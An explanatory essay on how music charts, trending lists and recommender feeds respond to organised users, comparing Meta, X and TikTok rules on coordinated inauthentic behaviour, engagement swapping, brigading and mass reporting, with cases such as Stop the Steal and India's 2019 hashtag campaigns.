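# Telling Organised Enthusiasm from Manipulation in Ranking Systems

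## How ranking systems read behaviour, and how organised users affect them

A ranking system orders items for an audience using signals, which are recorded actions such as plays, likes, shares, votes and ratings. Music charts, trending lists, recommender feeds and star ratings are all ranking systems. Because the signals come from the public, a group of people can change the order by agreeing to act together. Fans might arrange to play a new single all weekend, or volunteers for a political party might post the same hashtag at the same minute. Some of this looks like ordinary enthusiasm and some looks like cheating, and the people who run rankings have to decide which is which, even when everyone involved is a real person with a single account.

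Designers of social media rankings use popularity as a stand-in for quality, according to *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022), so anyone who can inflate a popularity figure gains exposure, influence and sometimes money. In response, some people began selling likes and followers, and groups of ordinary users agreed to retweet one another.

### Adding up plays

The simplest ranking system is a count. ARIA (2026), the industry body behind Australia's official music charts, describes one in its code of practice. Record companies register their titles, and shops and streaming services send in the week's figures. ARIA then tests the data for anomalies and converts plays into an equivalent number of sales, using one conversion factor for paid subscriptions and another for services funded by advertising. The titles with the biggest totals rank highest.

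Suppose 400 fans agree to play a song 30 times each in a week, for a total of 12,000 plays, while 10,000 unconnected listeners play another song once each. The fans' song ranks higher if the system counts plays, but the other song ranks higher if the system counts listeners. Capping the plays counted per listener at any number below 25 would also put the other song ahead.

All of these totals are arithmetically correct, and which one is right for the chart depends on what the chart is for. ARIA says both that its charts exist to report on "music consumption" and that they "rank the popularity of recorded music". The fans did consume the song 12,000 times. But a reader who uses the chart to judge popularity will probably assume that a bigger number means more people, and in this case it means fewer.

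Charts are rarely plain counts. Spotify calculates its chart figures with a formula that excludes some streams depending on "streaming behavior", though the artist still earns royalties on them. ARIA discards abnormal patterns that nobody can adequately explain. A promotion that the record company has notified in advance counts as an explanation, so organised buying is not in itself grounds for exclusion. Albums sold at an artist's in-store appearance are real purchases, but they are weak evidence of what people are buying elsewhere. ARIA's shop data are a sample, so it normally scales physical album sales up to represent the whole country, but it counts these in-store sales at face value.

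### Rewarding sudden growth

A trending list measures changes in popularity. X's *Trends Recommendations* describes trends as topics that are popular now, rather than ones that have been popular for a while. The company counts how often each phrase appears in posts over several lengths of time and uses statistical algorithms to turn those counts into a score. It leaves out posts from accounts it does not consider credible, such as new ones with few followers.

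A made-up example shows why timing matters. One phrase normally appears in 1,000 posts an hour and climbs to 1,500, while another normally appears in 10 and climbs to 600. A score based on proportional growth puts the second phrase far ahead, though fewer people are using it. So 600 people who agree to post in the same hour can outrank a much larger conversation. The same 600 posts spread over a day would add 25 an hour and would probably go unnoticed.

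*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) describes how India's governing party ran Twitter campaigns during the 2019 election. Organisers used WhatsApp groups to circulate documents containing a few hundred ready-written tweets for a chosen hashtag, and volunteers pasted them into their own Twitter accounts at a set time. Of 75 such campaigns, 62 trended across India on the day. A filter against new accounts and bots would do little to stop these campaigns, because the volunteers were real people whose accounts were not new.

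The campaigns gained less from trending than the success rate suggests. Schlessinger and colleagues studied the Indian hashtags and a set from Turkey that attackers had promoted through compromised accounts. They estimated that reaching the trending list raised the number of new tweets by 60 to 130 per cent within five minutes. This amounted to about one extra tweet a minute, although the list also brought the hashtags to users outside the campaigners' own networks.

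### Predicting engagement

A recommender feed builds a different order for each viewer. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version of X's "For You" feed builds that order. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the viewer follows and from accounts they don't. Machine-learning models score each candidate by predicting how the viewer will engage with it. Filters remove posts that are stale, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

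The documentation for a newer version, from X (2026), gives the scoring rule. From the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares, a model estimates the probability of 15 possible actions, and the system adds them up with weights:

final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Liking and reposting have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a block scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. The system sorts the candidate posts by this score.

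Organised actions work here through the data from which the model learns who resembles whom, since there is no public total for a group to push up. If several hundred folk-music fans arrange to like one politician's posts, a model trained on their activity may predict that folk-music fans who took no part in the arrangement will like that politician too. Instagram offers a more direct route. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) studies groups whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts. It describes two effects beyond the added likes: Instagram gives more exposure to posts with more engagement, and it tends to show people posts that the accounts they follow have engaged with.

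Engineers have long known that very active users can skew a model. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system YouTube used at the time. In a summary of the paper, hardikp (2017) highlights one of its practical lessons, which is to take a fixed number of training examples from each user so that a small, busy group does not dominate. This limits the influence of a fan who watches a video 30 times, but not of 10,000 fans who arrange to watch it once each.

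Outsiders would struggle to work out how far a given group could move the feed on X. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The missing material included ranking weights.

### Why independence matters

In all three designs, each action serves as a small piece of evidence about what people like, and the pieces add up properly only if they are roughly independent. Twelve thousand plays by 400 people cannot be evidence of more than 400 people's tastes. If the 400 have also agreed on what to play, they are evidence of less than that. Statisticians have a standard formula for the loss: *n* observations with an average correlation of ρ between them carry about as much information as

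n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 400 fans and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about 10. The fans' liking for the song may be perfectly real. Their plays are just a poor guide to what anybody outside the group would enjoy.

Ordinary listeners do not act independently either, so dependence alone is not a sign of manipulation. They hear the same radio stations and copy their friends, and things go viral because people respond to one another. The Integrity Institute, an organisation concerned with the safety of online platforms, adds that a coordinated campaign tends to raise the same figures that platforms try to raise, such as engagement and revenue. Such a figure is the system's optimisation target, the measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers want. A company that watches only this figure can mistake a successful campaign for a product that is working well.

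### What researchers mean by coordination

Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 84 papers on coordinated online behaviour and found that most used either Facebook's definition or one tailored to their own detection method. They define it more generally as "a group of users who perform synergic actions in pursuit of an intent". "Synergic" means that the actions reinforce one another and can achieve more together than they would singly. An observer can normally see only the actions and has to infer the intent, and the users may misrepresent who they are.

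The survey then describes coordinated behaviour along four dimensions:

- **Authenticity** is how genuine and open the actors are. Activists usually score high and networks of bots score low.
- **Harmfulness** covers damage done online or offline. Coordinated harassment is a clear case, and people pooling information after a disaster are a clear case of the opposite.
- **Orchestration** is the degree of planning. One controller may direct everything, as with a botnet, or a crowd may organise itself, as the retail investors who drove up GameStop shares in 2021 did on Reddit. At the far end nobody plans anything and people simply converge on the same hashtag.
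- **Time-variance** is how much the behaviour changes. Spammers repeat a fixed pattern, while state-backed campaigns can run for years and adapt as they go.

Authenticity and harm vary independently. Some hate groups operate openly under their own names, which makes them authentic and harmful. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from the police, and Mannocci and colleagues class them as inauthentic and largely harmless. Harm is also harder to settle than authenticity. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* that people can disagree about whether the same protest or boycott is valuable or disruptive.

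Two features of the survey fit rankings less well. Its definition of coordination includes people who converge without a plan, but the dispute over rankings is about people who have arranged to act together, and the term is more useful if it means only that. The survey also classifies fandoms as authentic and harmless. That seems right if harm means abuse or disinformation, but it is less obvious to a musician whose song has been pushed out of the top ten by another artist's fans.

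### Four questions and five cases

The survey uses "authenticity" to cover both genuineness and openness, and everyday words such as "fake" and "organic" are even less precise. This loose usage mixes up four separate questions: whether the accounts are real, whether the people mean what they do, whether outsiders can see who organised the activity, and whether its effect is harmful. The combination of answers differs in each of five cases.

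| Case | Real accounts? | Do they mean it? | Organiser visible? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan streaming party | Yes | Yes | To other fans, less so to chart readers | Disputed |
| Engagement-swapping group | Yes | Mostly not | Not to people who see the likes | Often, and measurable |
| Paid supporters | Yes | Some do | Only if someone discloses the payment | Depends on the campaign |
| Party volunteers with a script | Yes | Probably | Not to people who read the posts | Disputed |
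| One person with ten accounts | No | Possibly | There is no separate organiser | Depends on what the system counts |

The 400 fans at the streaming party love the song, but by the thirtieth play some of them presumably have the sound off and are thinking about the chart. A fan can sincerely love an artist without playing the song each time because they want to hear it.

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied swapping groups in which members had to like and comment on at least the last five posts submitted by other members before they could receive engagement themselves. Software enforced the rule. The likes came from real people, who gave them in exchange for engagement with their own posts. To measure the harm, Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar compared members' interests, as shown by their text and photos, with those of the users who engaged with them. An advertiser who paid the normal rate for swapped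 engagement got 3 to 18 per cent of the value from groups open to any subject, and 60 to 85 per cent from groups restricted to one topic. In their model, a single-topic group can even do some good, because people with a shared interest otherwise engage with one another too little. The harm therefore differs widely between groups that look identical on the other three questions.

Paid supporters are hard to classify because payment does not show whether their support is sincere. A campaign may well pay people who would have backed it for free.

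Schlessinger and colleagues call the Indian party volunteers' campaigns astroturfing, which means a centrally directed effort passed off as spontaneous support. They also say that the hashtags were not necessarily distinct from natural political trends, and the volunteers posted from their personal accounts. "Astroturfing" is a fair description of the hidden organiser, but it would be an odd description of the volunteers' opinions.

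A person with ten accounts may be a very devoted fan. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) uses a similar case, one user with one fake account, to show that behaviour can be inauthentic without being coordinated. The effect of extra accounts on a ranking depends on what the ranking counts. On a chart of plays, ten accounts that play a song three times each add the same 30 plays as one account that plays it 30 times. In a poll with one vote per account, the person with ten accounts gets ten votes.

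### Where the line might lie

People hold four main views on these cases. Some define manipulation as deception, which rules out the ten accounts but allows the streaming party. Most platform rules lean this way, including Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which covers networks built around false identities. Others judge a campaign by the harm it does, so an honest campaign can still be unacceptable and a slightly dishonest one may not be worth acting against. A third group considers organising to influence a ranking legitimate, much like turning out voters, and would not restrict it at all. A fourth would stop sorting campaigns into good and bad and change how the system counts, for example by bridging, which ranks items by their support among people who usually disagree.

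These views differ on five questions, and there is evidence on each. The first is whether activity data can reveal manipulation. Every view that depends on catching manipulators requires that it can, at least some of the time. The second is whether organised fans distort music charts. If they barely do, the case for acting against them on grounds of harm is weak. The third is whether payment and central direction make real supporters inauthentic. People who agree that deception is the test still disagree about the volunteers and their script. The fourth, on which bridging depends, is whether agreement across groups remains a reliable signal when organised raters could pose as opponents and then agree on cue. The fifth is whether any optimisation target can distinguish a crowd that likes something from a crowd that has decided to push it, since both leave the same kind of record.

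## The view that manipulation means deception

On this view, a campaign becomes manipulation when it misleads people, above all about who is taking part. Fans can organise without misleading anyone. If 400 of them agree to play a song, a count of 400 listeners is accurate. Someone who plays the song from 400 accounts is manipulating the ranking, because they are deliberately making one listener look like 400.

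### Why identity is an attractive place to draw the line

A rule against coordination would apply to trade unions, charities and every political party with volunteers. Shannon McGregor, a researcher quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, says campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated social media work. A rule against false identity would not affect these groups as long as their supporters used their own accounts.

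Such a rule is also neutral about content. Nathaniel Gleicher led Facebook's work against influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public debate. He wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* in 2019 that most of what these operations post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic audiences. A moderator who judged only the words would have to either allow the operation's posts or delete the same opinion when sincere people expressed it. The words are even less useful as evidence because operations and real people copy each other. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's security staff have seen operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people share memes without knowing that an operation made them.

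False identities also leave evidence that investigators can find. *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) describes how TikTok staff look for accounts that share devices, conceal their location or use invented personas. Motives are much harder to check, because a fan who plays a song because she loves it and a fan who plays it to raise its chart position can leave identical records. Users can apply an identity rule to themselves, too. A volunteer knows whether she is posting from her own account, but she may not know whether the campaign will harm anyone.

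Besides using false identities, a campaign can deceive people about how popular something is or who is behind it. Meta's rule has varied over time in how many of these deceptions it covers.

### Meta's rule since 2018

*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) traces Facebook's approach to manipulation from a 2017 white paper, which used the phrase "false amplifiers" for coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts that aimed to manipulate political discussion. A year later the company switched to "coordinated inauthentic behavior", or CIB, which Gleicher (2018) explained in a video. The term applied to any set of users or Pages that cooperated to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Taken literally, this covers people who use their own names but hide a plan.

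The 2019 update sorted violations into three levels. If fake accounts were central to a domestic campaign, it counted as CIB, and Facebook would remove every account directly involved, including the authentic ones. If a government or a foreign actor was behind the campaign, Facebook would also remove everything else on its platforms that belonged to the people and organisations responsible. Lesser cases, such as spam and fake engagement, counted as plain "inauthentic behavior" and could lead to a warning, a temporary restriction, lower ranking or removal.

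The update also treated false popularity as deception. Gleicher listed hiding who runs an organisation alongside making it or its activity appear more popular than it is. A year later, Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, distinguished more sharply between CIB, which usually misleads people about who is behind an operation, and other inauthentic behaviour, which is mainly about getting content seen by more people, often for money.

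Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* gives the current rule and its earlier wordings. The lists of forbidden deceptions and of accounts covered by the rule have both become shorter.

| Wording | Which accounts it applied to | What users could not mislead people about |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Any account, Page, group or event | Identity, purpose and origin; popularity; the source of content |
| Middle | Inauthentic ones only | Identity, purpose and origin; popularity; who owns or controls a Page or account |
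| Current | Inauthentic ones only | Identity and origin |

Under the early wording, a strict moderator could have penalised the 400 fans for using their own accounts to give a false impression of a song's popularity. The middle wording ruled this out, because it applied only to inauthentic accounts. Popularity was still on the list in 2022, but Meta has since removed it.

The removal may matter less than it seems for fake accounts. Someone who uses 10,000 fake accounts to like a post is deceiving people about the identity of an audience, which the current rule still forbids. It is less clear whether the rule covers pages that hide a common owner, now that the list no longer mentions ownership.

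Meta has both broadened and narrowed its definition of CIB. An earlier version required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current one does not, so a purely commercial network can now qualify. False identities must still be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to look authentic. Meta's September 2026 threat report again describes CIB as networks that work together to mislead people using false identities (Meta, 2026). The report also covers much plainer deception than anything a fan club does, such as 5,000 Instagram accounts from Uganda that impersonated charities to collect donations.

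### Where the ban on fake popularity went

Meta's *Spam* rule applies to real accounts as well as fake ones. Users may not buy, sell or exchange engagement, which includes likes, shares, views, follows and the use of particular hashtags. They may not offer a prize draw in return for likes, or require people to share a post before seeing what it promises. They also may not post or engage with content "at very high frequencies", even by hand. Meta publishes no numerical limit, so a fan who replays a video all weekend can't tell whether they have exceeded it.

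These provisions ban creating false popularity through payment, exchange or sheer volume, but they don't ban misleading people about popularity in general. If 10,000 unpaid fans arrange to like a post once each, they break none of the provisions. The rule also expressly permits cross-promotion that isn't triggered by payment to a third party, so two musicians can agree to recommend each other's pages.

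Advertisers still face the broader prohibition. Meta's advertising rule, *Inauthentic behaviour*, bars them from using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about popularity, among other things.

Meta also used to have a milder remedy. Its *Inauthentic sharing* described how the company reduced the distribution of posts from people or Pages that artificially boosted views or engagement, for example through the coordinated spread of the same content at high rates by Pages that seemed unrelated. Meta wanted people to share authentically, and it wanted the feed to represent the whole community and not only those who share excessively. That second aim has little to do with deception, because a small group of tireless fans makes a feed less representative even if they are honest.

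Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* records that in December 2023 the company stopped demoting links that people had shared at high frequency. In July 2025 it removed the guideline on these links, along with one on "suspicious virality", and gave no reason. Meta may still limit such posts in ways it does not publish.

### Honest and dishonest networks that look the same

Rogers and Righetti studied what kinds of networks coordinate on Facebook. They started from about 2,400 public Pages and groups, most of which had shared links that Facebook's fact-checkers rated as problematic. Over several months, software checked which other Pages and groups were posting the same links at nearly the same time. Two accounts can do this once by chance but are unlikely to do it repeatedly, so the researchers kept only the most extreme cases, which had shared at least 23 links within 60 seconds of one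 another. An algorithm for finding communities divided the remaining 59 Pages and 684 groups into 19 networks.

Only one of the 19 was an influence operation. The others were media groups circulating news, political activists sharing memes, advertising networks promoting gambling and scams, and large public groups that advertisers had hijacked.

The influence operation was a set of anonymous Czech pages that all shared material from a source classified as disinformation. Its activity followed the same pattern as a network promoting the Daily Wire, an American conservative news site, with every member sharing everything. A more loosely organised political campaign resembled a network advertising online gambling. The researchers concluded that they could not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination by tactics alone and had to look at who the actors were.

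The cases varied in openness. The Czech pages did not identify themselves at all. The Daily Wire network's Pages had names and seemingly grassroots identities but did not disclose their link to the site. Supporters of Mexico's then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, were the most open, posting under identifiable names and making their politics plain.

This supports the deception view in one respect, since disclosure distinguished the networks when timing could not. It also creates a difficulty for that view, because the Daily Wire Pages weren't honest about their connections but weren't fake in the way the Czech pages were. However, this is a single comparison from a sample of Pages and groups with a history of sharing dubious links, so it tells us little about individual fans.

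Rogers and Righetti also argue that Meta has narrowed its definition of CIB so far that most of this activity can stay. In 2018 the company referred to "people or organisations" and counted spam networks as CIB. By 2022 it referred to "adversarial threat actors". They say Facebook would once have removed some of the networks it now permits.

The wording did change, but the Daily Wire is a poor illustration of the effect. *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?*, a 2020 Slate article by the legal scholar evelyn douek, recounts an earlier dispute over 14 large Facebook Pages that promoted the site while appearing independent. The Pages published the same articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook's head of security said that this was not CIB because the accounts were not fake, although the company later accepted that the Pages had broken its rules on branded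 content. So Facebook was already leaving such networks up in 2020, when its published rule covered more kinds of deception. The later wording may partly have brought the rule into line with what the company was already doing.

### X and TikTok

X's rules depend less on identity. *Authenticity* (2025), in force since April of that year, requires accounts to be transparent about their "source, identity, and popularity". A person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, such as one for work and one for a hobby, but may not use several accounts to boost the same hashtag or vote in the same poll.

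Two of X's provisions matter most for people with one account each. X allows "authentically coordinating with others" to express support for or opposition to a cause. It prohibits coordinating to exchange engagement, and coordinating with or paying others to inflate an account's likes, reposts, views or follows.

Some activity easily fits both. If 500 fans of a singer agree to repost her announcement at noon, they are expressing support together and also raising her repost count. X doesn't define "inflation", and it permits coordination only "in a non-violative manner", which in effect means that users may coordinate unless another rule forbids it. It is also unclear whether supporting a singer counts as supporting a cause.

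The prohibition covers figures on X itself. If the same fans use X to arrange a streaming party on Spotify, they don't inflate any figures on X, so it is up to Spotify and the chart to decide whether the plays are acceptable.

Other parts of the policy still depend on motive. For example, users may not add popular hashtags to their posts "with an intent to subvert or manipulate a conversation". A moderator applying this rule has to judge what the user intended, which an identity rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The penalties range from keeping a post out of trends and recommendations to suspending the account.

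TikTok uses a three-part test for covert influence operations, according to Pegum. Its investigators look for evidence that accounts are coordinating, that they are misleading users or TikTok's systems, and that they are trying to manipulate public debate. People who authentically work together to campaign for a social cause or express a shared political opinion do not violate the policy. Deception is mainly what distinguishes covert operations from these campaigns, since an ordinary political campaign could easily meet the other two criteria.

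TikTok handles fake engagement separately. It prohibits selling followers or likes, marketing services that artificially increase engagement, and giving instructions for doing so. It also treats manipulating engagement signals to spread content as spam. A fan club's guide to making a video trend might count as such instructions, depending on what "artificially" means.

Fake engagement is also far more common than covert influence. Pegum reports that TikTok disrupted more than 40 covert influence networks in 2024, up to early December, and blocked more than 36 billion fake likes in the first half of that year. The post does not define a fake like, so the total may include likes from real people who had agreed to help one another.

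### Applying the rules to the five cases

The table lists the five cases from the previous section as if each happened on the platform in question, so the streaming party becomes a group of fans replaying and liking a video.

| Case | Meta | X | TikTok, as Pegum describes it | Conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan streaming party | Allowed, unless the activity is too frequent | Unclear | Unclear | X allows joint support but bans joint inflation of figures; TikTok leaves "artificially" undefined |
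| Engagement-swapping group | Banned | Banned | Selling engagement is banned; unpaid swapping is not mentioned | Meta bans exchanging engagement but allows unpaid cross-promotion |
| Paid supporters | Paid likes banned; paid posts allowed if clearly labelled | Paying people to inflate figures is banned | Selling likes is banned | The X and TikTok rules described here do not address payment for a sincere opinion |
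| Party volunteers with a script | Allowed from their own accounts, unless they post too often | Joint campaigning allowed; repeated near-identical posts banned | Allowed if "authentic" | X's two provisions pull in opposite directions; none of these rules makes volunteers say who wrote the script |
| One person with ten accounts | Banned if the accounts pose as different people | Allowed for separate purposes; banned for boosting the same content | Fake personas and bulk automation are banned | TikTok's list does not mention a few accounts that one person runs by hand, though its spam rule may apply |

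The platforms come closest to agreeing about the person with ten accounts, which fits the view that manipulation means deception about identity. Their rules on swapping groups fit the view less well, because Meta and X both prohibit what these groups do even though every member uses a real account.

A defender can reply that the members are still deceiving people, because a like is normally taken to mean that someone liked the post, and these likes do not mean that. This is reasonable, but it requires judging sincerity, which is as hard to investigate as motive. The platforms avoid the problem by banning the exchange of likes. An agreement to exchange them often leaves evidence, such as written group rules or the software that enforced them in the groups Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied. A moderator who finds the agreement doesn't need to determine whether a member enjoyed a given photo.

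The same approach does not work for the streaming party. The fans also leave evidence, but it shows only that they agreed to support an artist they love. Whether they have deceived anyone depends on whether a reader thinks the chart figure counts plays or people, and the fans have said nothing false about either.

Academic definitions do not settle this either. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner and colleagues, 2025) defines such manipulation as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to make content more visible and to deceive audiences. The streaming party is orchestrated to make content more visible, but people disagree about it mostly because they disagree about whether it is meant to deceive.

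### Are coordination and authenticity matters of degree?

douek, who writes the name in lower case, thinks that this sort of trouble is unavoidable. Coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree", and almost everything online involves some attempt to please the algorithm. Deciding how much is too much is a value judgment, however technical the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" may sound. douek's Slate article lists questions that the published rules left open. How many accounts make a network? Is an account fake if its owner gives a false name, a false location or a misleading impression of who pays them?

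Its main example is a June 2020 prank in which young people on TikTok reserved tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa to inflate the expected attendance. They swapped advice on getting phone numbers to register with fake details, and they deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan. Many people found this funny. Douek asks how they would have felt if QAnon conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally.

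Facebook's head of security replied that the prank would not have counted as CIB, because it did not involve fake accounts or mislead users of the platform. The answer would be the same for the QAnon version, so the rule passes the neutrality test in this example. It passes because it excludes most of what made the prank deceptive, since the false registrations and any harm they did occurred off the platform.

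That year, Facebook's Gleicher acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour, and the company's *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) called for a wider discussion of what counts as acceptable political advocacy. Journalists also raised the question, including in WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, which followed the removal of accounts associated with the conservative group Turning Point Action.

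The best reply to douek is that a rule can draw a usable line through something that varies by degree. Speed limits do this well enough. A platform can also base its penalties on the part that is easiest to establish. Coordination ranges from two friends with similar tastes to a botnet, but whether an account belongs to the person it appears to belong to is usually a yes-or-no question. If a platform penalises users only when false identities are central, and never for coordination alone, it matters much less that nobody can say exactly where coordination begins.

 

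The comparison with speed limits has a weakness, though. Drivers can read the limit and check their speedometers, but a platform's users can't see the thresholds or most of the evidence, because the platform holds nearly all the data needed to decide whether an account is fake. Companies answer that publishing more would help people evade the rules. douek accepts that this may be true but doubts that they have struck the right balance. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) still lists false positives, the silencing of activism and opaque enforcement among the risks.

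Platforms could partly correct the secrecy without giving up the identity rule, by publishing more of their thresholds or letting outside auditors examine the evidence behind removals. The rule's narrowness is harder to fix. Limiting the rule to false identities makes it clearer but lets through the Pages that hide a common sponsor. Extending it to every misleading impression would catch those Pages, but moderators would have to decide what readers think a trending hashtag or a play count means. Even the broader rule would not cover people who organise harassment openly under their own names, and Meta has used a separate policy, based on harm, against some networks of real accounts.

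## The view that harm should decide

Suppose 500 people, all using their own names, flood a nurse's profile with abuse because she works at a vaccination clinic. They have deceived nobody, but people who think harm should decide would still call the campaign unacceptable because it harms her.

They also argue that a campaign can do harm that isn't visible in any single post. One comment telling the nurse to resign is ordinary criticism, but 5,000 in an evening might drive her off the platform. A moderator who reads them one at a time may find nothing to remove. Facebook had a much larger version of this problem after the 2020 US presidential election.

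### How Facebook missed Stop the Steal

Stop the Steal was a movement that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the election. A Facebook task force reviewed how the company had handled it, and BuzzFeed News published the text of the leaked review in April 2021.

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, it gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, with over a million more people wanting to join, before Facebook removed it on 5 November. Other groups with the same slogan quickly replaced it.

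Invitations from other users accounted for 67 per cent of the people who joined these groups. "Super-inviters", who had each invited more than 500 people, made up 0.3 per cent of inviters but sent 30 per cent of the invitations. The largest group had 137 of them, and 88 of those also ran other Stop the Steal groups. (The review gives the 67 per cent figure for all invitations, although BuzzFeed News's article credits the 137 with that share of members.) Facebook had already limited each person to 100 invitations a day and added an hourly limit for some new groups, but the groups still grew substantially.

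The growth was only partly organised. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82 per cent of inviters invited fewer than ten people.

Facebook assessed each group and Page separately and removed one only when its violations passed a threshold. The task force wrote that posts and comments "individually tended not to violate", even when hate and misinformation surrounded them. The company also classified Stop the Steal differently from the later "Storm the Capitol" events, so it could not add up violations across the two. Staff recognised a single movement only after rioters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

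The pattern was clearer in aggregate. Nearly 43 per cent of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89 per cent of all civic groups. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a large, busy group will reach five such items sooner than a small, quiet one. The task force also looked at 6,450 people who used the movement's language heavily and found that 63 per cent had direct contact with others in the set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since members of a fan club would probably have a high rate of contact too.

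The task force concluded that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". Most of the groups' administrators were authentic, so a rule against false identities did not apply to them. However, 125 of the 137 super-inviters had probably hidden where they lived. A broad rule against deception might have caught some of them, but it would not have covered people who shared the slogan because they believed it.

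The task force considered rapid growth a warning sign when hate or incitement accompanied it, but not in itself. It noted that democratic movements, human rights campaigns and advertisers may all legitimately use the same techniques to recruit quickly.

### A policy for networks of real people

Facebook first acted against such movements without announcing a rule. After the riot, some activists tried to start a "Patriot Party" as an alternative to the Republicans. *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox Business republished, describes how engineers made the party's content harder to share, reduced the visibility of its groups and restricted its super-inviters. Facebook's researchers had found a lot of hate speech and some links to armed movements, but starting a party broke no Facebook rule. In April 2021 the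 company tried similar measures on Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions, demoting its posts in feeds and stopping many users from receiving notifications about them.

Facebook's public policy came on 16 September 2021. Gleicher's *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* defined "coordinated social harm" by three main features: the network consists primarily of authentic users, they organise to violate Facebook's policies systematically, and they cause harm on or off the platform. Facebook could then act against the core of the network as a whole, reducing the reach of its content or disabling its accounts, Pages and groups. Its justification was that the network could do far more harm in total than any one post. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) adds that officials wanted a rule for movements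 that fell short of "dangerous organization", a label the company typically gave to violent extremist groups.

Facebook applied the policy to Querdenken the same day. It removed just under 150 accounts, Pages and groups and blocked links to the network's websites, but allowed the rest of the movement to stay. Gleicher said the people behind the network had used authentic and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence.

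The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, later described a very similar policy against "coordinated violating networks". *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) says Meta used it to remove about 2,000 accounts, Pages and groups in India that targeted women with sexual content and harassment, and about 200 in South Africa that organised harassment of migrants. Earlier that year, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reported action against a network in the Philippines that claimed credit for defacing websites and taking them offline, including news organisations' sites.

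### Brigading and mass reporting

Meta has separate rules for two tactics that need many people. Brigading means sending someone massed hostile comments or messages. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a presentation to an internal policy meeting, acknowledged that large groups also contact one person as a form of activism, and that there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. Staff proposed grading the likely impact on the target by four elements:

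| Element | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Private individuals, constituents | Public figures, accounts with high reach | State-linked actors, adversarial networks |
| Coordination | No evidence of any | Calls to action | Extensive, covert or adversarial networks |
| Behaviour | Permitted content in public | Objectionable content in private spaces, such as inboxes | Rule-breaking content, or targeting for a protected characteristic |
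| Target | Companies, brands, governments | Any individual | Vulnerable individuals, such as minors and human rights defenders |

The resulting policy went further than the one on coordinated social harm, because it depended on the target's vulnerability rather than on a broken content rule. In *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, Davis (2021) announced that the company would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as dissidents, even if the content would otherwise be allowed.

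In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher (2021) described the first brigading network Meta announced, which belonged to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V in Italy and France. Its members mass-commented on posts to intimidate doctors, journalists and elected officials. Nimmo and colleagues reported that a network of about 300 accounts in India harassed activists and comedians, and that participants celebrated a "successful raid" when a target hid or deleted a post.

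In mass reporting, many users falsely report someone to get them or their posts removed. Gleicher's example is a network in Vietnam that submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Some members of an Indonesian network created accounts impersonating real people, then reported those people for impersonation.

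Mass reporting comes closest of all these cases to manipulating a ranking, because the organisers feed false signals into a system that acts on them. It is easier to judge than a streaming party, though, because a moderator can check whether the person reported broke a rule, while a play involves no accusation to check.

### What remains in 2026

The brigading rule is largely unchanged. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* still bans directed mass harassment of at-risk people. Meta may also disable accounts in adversarial networks that harass any individual with content or behaviour "deemed to be objectionable in local context".

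Meta's *Account Integrity* keeps the substance of coordinated social harm but no longer uses the name. The company may restrict or disable accounts for coordination within a network that "persistently or egregiously" violates its policies, even if the accounts aren't fake.

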